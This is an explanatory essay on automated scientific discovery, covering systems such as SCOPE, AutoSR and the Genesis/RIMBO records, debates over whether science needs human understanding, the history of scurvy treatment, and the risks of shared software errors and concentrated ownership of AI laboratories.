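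Looking for large terms that cancel also helps. In a separate test with GPT-5.5, SCOPE studied the force that a wind turbine exerts on the air, using data generated from a published formula. The formula adds two humps, one on each side of the centre, whereas SCOPE's equation subtracts a narrow hump from a wide one. At the centre of the rotor, the equation subtracts 260.15 from 260.59 to get 0.44, close to the true 0.45. SCOPE's report warned against reading these terms as two enormous opposing forces and kept the two-hump formula as an alternative, although the agents' vote had favoured the wrong form. The report's 11 claims were compared with a list of ten facts, giving seven full matches and three partial ones. With partial matches counted as half, its mechanism insight score was 2 × 8.5/21, or 0.81.

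### Reports and records that others can check

*AutoSR* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also produces a report, but it does so by searching through whole investigations. It starts with data, background knowledge and any conditions the equation must satisfy. One agent proposes an equation, writes code to test it and records its reasoning, including failed attempts. A second agent reruns important calculations, looks for unsupported conclusions and scores the work. The program stores all this as one investigation and uses the scores to decide which investigation to extend. Its final report presents the leading equation with its evidence and limitations, a map of the search and the next four candidates. A scientist can therefore see what the program rejected, which Eureqa's operators could not.

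Zhang and colleagues tested AutoSR on nine problems chosen for their difficulty. Three came from a collection in cosmology and astroparticle physics, and none of 12 published programs had solved them. The other six were rearranged physics formulas from LLM-SRBench. AutoSR recovered a correct equation for all nine. The successful proposals took about six to 33 minutes each, not counting the reviews and the other branches of the search. Zhang and colleagues report only one successful run per problem and can't rule out that the language model had memorized some of the formulas.

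They did not assess the reports, so the nine successes are evidence that AutoSR can find equations, but not that it can explain them. They also acknowledge that the reviewer may not be independent if both agents rely on similar training. A shared misconception would receive a high score, and the program would then work more on the wrong branch.

A formal record of revisions has the more modest purpose of preserving how a model changed. Genesis will need one because King's group expects it to make hundreds of thousands of revisions to its models of yeast. Tiukova and colleagues describe RIMBO, an ontology (a fixed vocabulary with defined relationships between its terms) for recording such revisions. Each entry describes a change and the reason for it, and the entries link each version of the model to the next. King argues that such systems should keep superseded versions and a list of unexplained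 anomalies, so that later users can reconstruct why a claim changed.

The group has used RIMBO to record one published update of a yeast model, one change proposed by a program, and thousands of simulated revisions. This shows that the format can hold the information. A biologist could use these records to find out why a reaction was added to the model and which experiment prompted the change, but the recorded reason may still be wrong.

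A good record also makes independent replication easier. Running the same program again on the same data tests little more than the software, because errors from a dimming lamp or a contaminated well would affect both runs in the same way. A second laboratory should make its own measurements and repeat the intervention the explanation depends on. For the enzyme, that means doubling the amount of enzyme or counting the occupied sites, since reproducing the curve alone would only show again that it levels off.

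## Whether science can do without human understanding

Finding out why a curve levels off can take more equipment and more experiments than finding the curve, and Wikswo doubts that scientists always need to know. According to Vanderbilt University, he expects automated methods to let them control biological systems that they can't completely explain, and to develop much better drugs as a result. His argument has four steps:

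1. A cell has too many interacting parts for anyone to understand it completely.
2. A machine can find equations that predict how the cell will respond to chemicals and other inputs.
3. Someone who can predict the responses can choose the inputs that produce the one she wants.
4. Scientists can therefore control cells, and treat disease, without a complete explanation.

If describing a mammalian cell really takes 100,000 equations, almost certainly nobody could understand one completely. Wikswo also quotes Emerson Pugh's remark from 1938 that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. But Pugh's remark is about brains studying brains, so it doesn't show that a brain can't understand a yeast cell.

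Whether a machine can find the equations is less certain, since Eureqa found them for simulated yeast using data that no one can collect from a living cell. Prediction also gives control only while the cell stays much as it was in the experiments. In the earlier example of messages and proteins, one equation fitted two cells that would respond very differently to an extra copy of the gene. A doctor adding the gene could not have predicted the response from the equation.

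Wikswo concludes only that a complete explanation is unnecessary. In the same article, he argues that robot scientists could supply the data people need to understand living systems. He names no drug or therapy, so the medical benefit was still a forecast.

### Murphy's case against explanation

Murphy (2020) goes much further in *Self-driving instruments*, telling biologists to accept that living systems are complex and follow no rules, and that nobody can measure everything. He concludes that "human understanding is not possible", that people can only build predictive models, and that nobody should expect to interpret or explain those models. He also considers hypotheses useless and thinks people can't be relied on to choose experiments.

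He argues from history that there are no rules. Biologists once had laws such as "one gene, one enzyme", but by the 1970s they were finding more and more exceptions. For example, cells can make several proteins from one gene by assembling its RNA copy in different ways, and short pieces of RNA can silence genes.

However, biologists later explained both exceptions well enough to design drugs around them. Nusinersen, which US regulators approved in 2016, treats an inherited muscle-wasting disease by changing how cells assemble the RNA copy of a single gene. Patisiran, approved two years later, uses short pieces of RNA to silence the gene behind a rare nerve disease. The old laws were too simple, and biologists replaced them with a longer list of mechanisms, many of which people understand.

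Murphy bases his claim about experiments on two studies of active learning. One is the study of drugs and proteins in mouse cells. In the other, his group tested a program by replaying about a million stored results from 177 laboratory tests on 20,000 compounds. The program found 57% of the active compounds after covering only 2.5% of the possible combinations, far more than a random search would find. The group compared it with random choice and with a standard method of predicting a compound's effect from its structure. The result is evidence that programs choose better than chance, but no chemist took part, so it doesn't show that they choose better than people.

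Murphy still wants researchers to set the goals and invent new ways of measuring. To invent a useful measurement, someone has to suspect what the existing ones are missing. Seeing what might be wrong with Adam's conclusion about YIL033C, for instance, required knowledge of kinases. That knowledge is a small part of the understanding that Murphy considers impossible.

### Explaining part of a cell

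Murphy's conclusion follows from complexity only if an incomplete explanation is worthless. The protein that blocks its own gene is a good test of that premise.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, take their standard of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without calculating exactly. With d = 1, the protein settles where production equals breakdown:

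k/(1 + x²) = x

When there is a lot of protein, the 1 hardly matters, so k is roughly x³. A biologist can see from this that making production a thousand times stronger would raise the protein level only about tenfold. Solving the equation exactly gives a similar result, with x rising from 2 to about 21.5 as k rises from 10 to 10,000. She doesn't need to know anything about the 10,000 or more other proteins in the cell to work this out.

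Her forecast could fail if one of those proteins also affected the gene, so partial explanations need testing. But they would be worthless only if the parts of a cell were so interdependent that leaving one out ruined every forecast. Some parts do depend on each other this closely. For example, a cell can survive losing either gene in certain pairs, but not both. Many explanations can still leave out most of the cell, because other parts are much less interdependent. ATP's inhibition of one enzyme explains much of the rhythm of yeast metabolism, and a biochemist can follow that explanation without a model of the whole cell.

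King agrees that no one could remember every dependency in a whole-cell model. He would have machines run the full model and give people layered explanations, so that they could examine the model at whatever level of detail they needed. No one has yet achieved this for a cell.

### Lemons, limes and scurvy

Doctors have often had treatments that worked long before they could explain why. Scurvy once killed large numbers of sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different remedies to six pairs of sailors with the disease, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind wrongly thought that damp air caused scurvy by blocking perspiration. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its fleet in 1795 anyway, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

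This is good evidence for Wikswo's view. Chemists did not identify the active substance, vitamin C, until about 1932. If the navy had insisted on an explanation first, it would have waited about 185 years after Lind's trial, and many sailors would have died.

In the 1860s, however, the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies. Many doctors believed that the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, and limes are just as acidic. But they contain much less vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed most of it. Few people noticed, because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors usually reached fresh food before scurvy could develop. Then George Nares's Arctic expedition of 1875–76 suffered a serious outbreak even though its ships carried lime juice. Some doctors concluded that juice had never worked and blamed tainted meat, and scurvy continued to strike polar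 expeditions into the twentieth century.

So the treatment failed when someone changed a part of it whose role nobody understood. Murphy's remedy, continual experiments to improve the model, would have caught the mistake only if someone had kept testing the juice on people or animals with scurvy, because ordinary voyages no longer provided enough cases. But a false explanation also did some of the damage. Without its theory about acid, the navy might have kept using lemons, or it might have switched to limes anyway because they were easier to get from British colonies.

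Researchers corrected the mistake well before they knew the chemistry. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs develop scurvy on a diet of grain, so researchers could test foods on them. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London reported that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was nearly useless. They knew only that some foods contain a substance that prevents scurvy and that processing or storage can destroy it. That explanation was very incomplete, but it was enough to show why lime juice had failed to prevent scurvy.

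### Bystanders to an oracle

Strogatz expects explanations to become rarer, and unlike Murphy he regrets it. Horgan's *The End of Insight* summarises a 2006 essay in which Strogatz observed that mathematicians were using enormous computer calculations to establish whether a statement was true, and were less and less able to see why. He reasoned that physics would follow, and then biology. He also feared a new authoritarianism, with science in the place of politics or religion. On Radiolab he said that people might become bystanders who listen to an oracle without understanding its answers, and that the period in which humans could know why things are true might be only a moment in history.

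This is a forecast based on an analogy, and some cases even in mathematics suggest otherwise. Krenn and colleagues describe a program whose results hinted at a link between previously unconnected properties of knots. Mathematicians used the hint to form a conjecture and prove new theorems.

Krenn and colleagues also describe a computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure. Chemists expected densely packed NH₃ molecules, but the search found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The chemists recognised that hydrogen had moved from one molecule to another, as in an acid-base reaction, and could then use the idea without running more simulations. Krenn and colleagues call a computer used in this way an artificial muse. They collected dozens of stories from scientists who use computers. Success stories can show that people sometimes come to understand what a computer has found,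 but not how often.

Replying to Strogatz on the same programme, Süel said he saw no reason for gloom because he expected people to find simple principles in the end, but he offered no evidence for this. When a presenter asked who "we" would be if a robot made the discovery, Süel said he would be happy if he and the machine had added to the overall understanding.

By 2018 Strogatz allowed that machines might be programmed to explain themselves, and that this could begin "a new era of insight". He thought the era would be brief, because the machines would eventually move beyond what they could explain to us. But he thought people might not mind its ending if the machines cured their diseases. Horgan replies that science has always been more about power than understanding. His example is quantum mechanics, which physicists use to build devices although they can't agree on what it means.

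Quantum mechanics is a weaker example of science without understanding than it seems. Physicists disagree about what the theory implies about reality, but they can foresee many of its consequences without an exact calculation. For instance, they know that squeezing an electron into a smaller space raises its lowest possible energy. By de Regt and Dieks's standard, this ability counts as understanding, so the engineers who used the theory had more than its predictions to work from.

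Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that is never wrong about any chemical reaction or protein, and they say scientists still wouldn't be satisfied. The disagreement is partly about values. The philosopher Carl Hempel regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of science, and someone who agrees with him and wants only better drugs may be content with the oracle. But that person would still have to decide what to ask it. There may be far too many combinations of factors to ask about every one, and an idea of how the factors work would help narrow the choice.

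A machine might also come to understand something and teach it to people. Krenn and colleagues found no example of this by 2022, but they propose a test. A teacher, who may be a machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions both. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. Textbooks teach people without understanding anything, and *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) argues that a machine, too, may not need to understand a discovery to bring people new understanding, as long as it can communicate what they need.

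The proposed test has a more serious gap because Krenn and colleagues set aside whether the explanation is true. A teacher could pass by fluently explaining and effectively teaching the false theory that acidity prevents scurvy. The referee would also need experimental results that contradict the theory.

### Expert judges and scientific revolutions

Lipson has a more practical reason for keeping people involved: an expert must judge whether an equation is useful. He assumes that the expert judges this better than the machine does.

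The evidence for that is mixed. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working together did better, on average, than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were especially common in decision tasks, and when the AI was better than the people, adding people often made the result worse. King concludes that authority should go to whichever has proved more reliable at the task. Applying that rule requires someone to score the answers, which is possible for sorting images but not for explaining equations like Süel's, because nobody knows the right answer.

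The physicists Elihu Abrahams and Philip Anderson doubted that machines could make the most important kind of discovery. They drew on Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, in which researchers solve problems using accepted concepts, and revolutions, in which they replace those concepts. In a 2009 letter responding to the work on Eureqa and Adam, they wrote of such machines, "we see no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution". Communications of the ACM reports that Abrahams had seen nothing since to change his mind.

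Eureqa fits their description, because it only combines the variables and operations that people give it. But failing to see a mechanism is a weak general argument, since nobody can describe how a person has a revolutionary idea either. Some programs do add concepts. The program Sir Isaac introduced a hidden variable that served as velocity, though physicists had known about it for centuries. King describes newer systems in which a language model proposes concepts and a logic program checks whether they are consistent and account for the examples. He calls this a research programme rather than a finished result.

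King has become more optimistic. He told Communications of the ACM that Adam knew more facts than any human but had no deep understanding of biology, and that what great scientists do was "still a long way off". In 2026 he writes that progress towards machines that make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050 is ahead of schedule. That is his own judgement, and he also says that present systems rarely rebuild their conceptual foundations. So the record up to 2026 gives Abrahams and Anderson some support, but it can't show that they will remain right.

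A revolution in Kuhn's sense also changes how a community of scientists thinks. If a program found a correct new theory that nobody could understand, the theory might lead to new technology, but physicists would go on thinking in the old concepts.

### Believing that one understands

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who rely on AI may not notice that they lack understanding, unlike Strogatz's bystanders, who know they don't understand the oracle. They describe three illusions, and the systems in the earlier sections illustrate the conditions for each.

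In the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand something in more detail than they do. A scientist might treat a model built for prediction as an explanation, although even a very accurate model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those their AI tools can test. Someone who trusted Adam's results on YIL033C could easily have made this mistake. In the illusion of objectivity, scientists think a tool is neutral, although its builders' choices affect what it finds. Schmidt and Lipson's claim to have used no prior knowledge of physics encourages this mistake, since they chose the variables and the data.

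In experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew themselves, and so did students who answered test questions with help from AI. These experiments didn't measure how often scientists make the same mistake in their own fields. Messeri and Crockett's larger claim, that scientists may produce more while understanding less, is a forecast. They don't oppose all use of AI, and they consider the risk low for routine tasks or for work that scientists could have done themselves.

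In some experiments, people preferred simple, quantitative explanations and overestimated how much they understood. Eureqa's equations are both simple and quantitative. A scientist may therefore be more likely to overrate her understanding of a short equation than of a neural network, which is obviously hard to interpret. This is a reason not to treat a readable formula as an explanation in itself.

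Messeri and Crockett doubt that better software alone can dispel these illusions. King proposes measuring what people can do after receiving an explanation, using a scale devised by the computer scientist Donald Michie. A weak learning program improves its predictions, a strong one also states what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong one also teaches people, so that they perform better than they could by studying the data alone. By this standard, Eureqa was strong at most when it produced equations for Süel's bacteria.

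In 2018 Stephen Muggleton and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. People could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but they could apply a definition that a program had learned to cases they hadn't seen. This is evidence that a machine's finding can improve human performance. But a person can apply a definition correctly without knowing why it holds, so a test of understanding should also include questions about what would happen if something in the system changed.

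### Biology's "bitter lesson"

In July 2026, Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, revived the case for doing without explanations. *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that biologists are learning what AI researchers learned before them. The phrase "bitter lesson" comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who wrote in 2019 that AI had advanced most when researchers stopped building in their own knowledge and let programs use growing computing power. Albergotti writes that drugs found through brute-force analysis of huge datasets are about to reach the market. He expects future treatments to come from pattern recognition and automated trial and error, without a human-like understanding of science.

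Nearly all of this is a forecast. Albergotti had spent most of a week talking to people in biotechnology, but he names no drug and gives no data. Finding drugs by brute force would also not be new. Eve found the effect of TNP-470 by ordinary screening, and enzyme tests then confirmed its target, so a drug found by luck can still be explained later.

Sutton's lesson is also about how to build programs that perform well, and it doesn't imply that people have no use for explanations of what the programs find. The lesson may not transfer easily to research on cells, either. A chess program can play millions of games against itself because the rules are exact and each game takes almost no time, whereas each of Adam's experiments typically took four days. Albergotti argues that better instruments and round-the-clock laboratories will supply the data. But King warns that a million software agents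 producing hypotheses could create a bottleneck, because laboratories would still have to test the hypotheses.

In Kabra and colleagues' tests, built-in knowledge in the form of a fixed library of mechanisms seemed to help when the library contained the right law and to hurt when it didn't. Similarly, in the history of scurvy, false ideas about acid did harm, and a correct but incomplete idea fixed the problem.

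### Benefits and practical costs

King expects automated science to be faster, cheaper and easier to reproduce, and to study systems too complicated for people alone. Machines can consider thousands of rival hypotheses and record the failed experiments that people seldom publish. Scientists at small universities could use laboratories they could never afford to build. His own robots have shown that machines can run more experiments than people and record them in detail, but the gains he expects for science as a whole are still forecasts, as are many of the dangers he describes.

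Researchers have already documented many cases in which predictions failed outside the conditions of the original experiments. For example, Sir Isaac's predictions for simulated yeast became much worse when the range of starting points was doubled. An explanation wouldn't have removed the error, but it can help people guess which changes will make predictions unreliable.

Undetected error is a greater risk when many laboratories use the same program. King calls this the "industrialisation of error". Suppose 100 laboratories each measure a quantity with an independent error of about 10%. The average of their results will typically be within about 1% of the truth. But if they all use software that reads 5% too high, the average will be about 5% too high however many laboratories take part, and their agreement will make it look reliable. Someone who knows roughly what the result should be, and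 why, has a chance of noticing the error. Messeri and Crockett add that when scientists combine many models built only to predict, errors become hard to trace or even detect.

US regulators can approve a drug that trials have shown to be safe and effective even if nobody knows how it works. But a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 5% chance of missing altogether a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Trials also can't cover every combination of drugs that patients take, but doctors who know which liver enzyme breaks a drug down know which combinations to worry about first.

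The automatically controlled tumour treatment that Wikswo has in mind could be harder to approve than a pill. If the program kept revising its model after the trial, patients would receive a different treatment from the one tested. With an explanation, regulators could at least judge whether a revision was likely to matter.

Lost skill is harder to measure. King points out that young scientists develop judgement through routine work, such as preparing samples and inspecting raw data. If machines do all of it, a scientist may not recognise a misleading analysis or know why an automated experiment has failed. People would then be out of practice when an unusual fault required their help. No one has shown that this is happening in automated laboratories, but the GPT-5 project shows why it would matter. Some of its early results were unreliable until staff corrected the stock solutions. King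 would redesign scientific training rather than preserve inefficient work for its own sake.

Finally, people who can't explain a result depend on whoever owns the system that produced it. King fears "a new scientific aristocracy" of states, companies and universities that can afford the computers, data and automated laboratories. These institutions would decide which questions the machines are used to study. Horgan is less worried about machines taking over than about powerful corporations and governments using them to gain more power.

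Eureqa began as a free download and ended up under DataRobot's ownership. Scientists could keep using and checking the equations published from it, whoever owned the program. But a laboratory that only sends questions to a company's model can no longer get predictions if the company withdraws the model, and may not notice if the company changes it. King recommends that public funders treat computing and automated laboratories as shared facilities, like telescopes. That would give more scientists access to the machines, but they would still need the models and records to check the answers.
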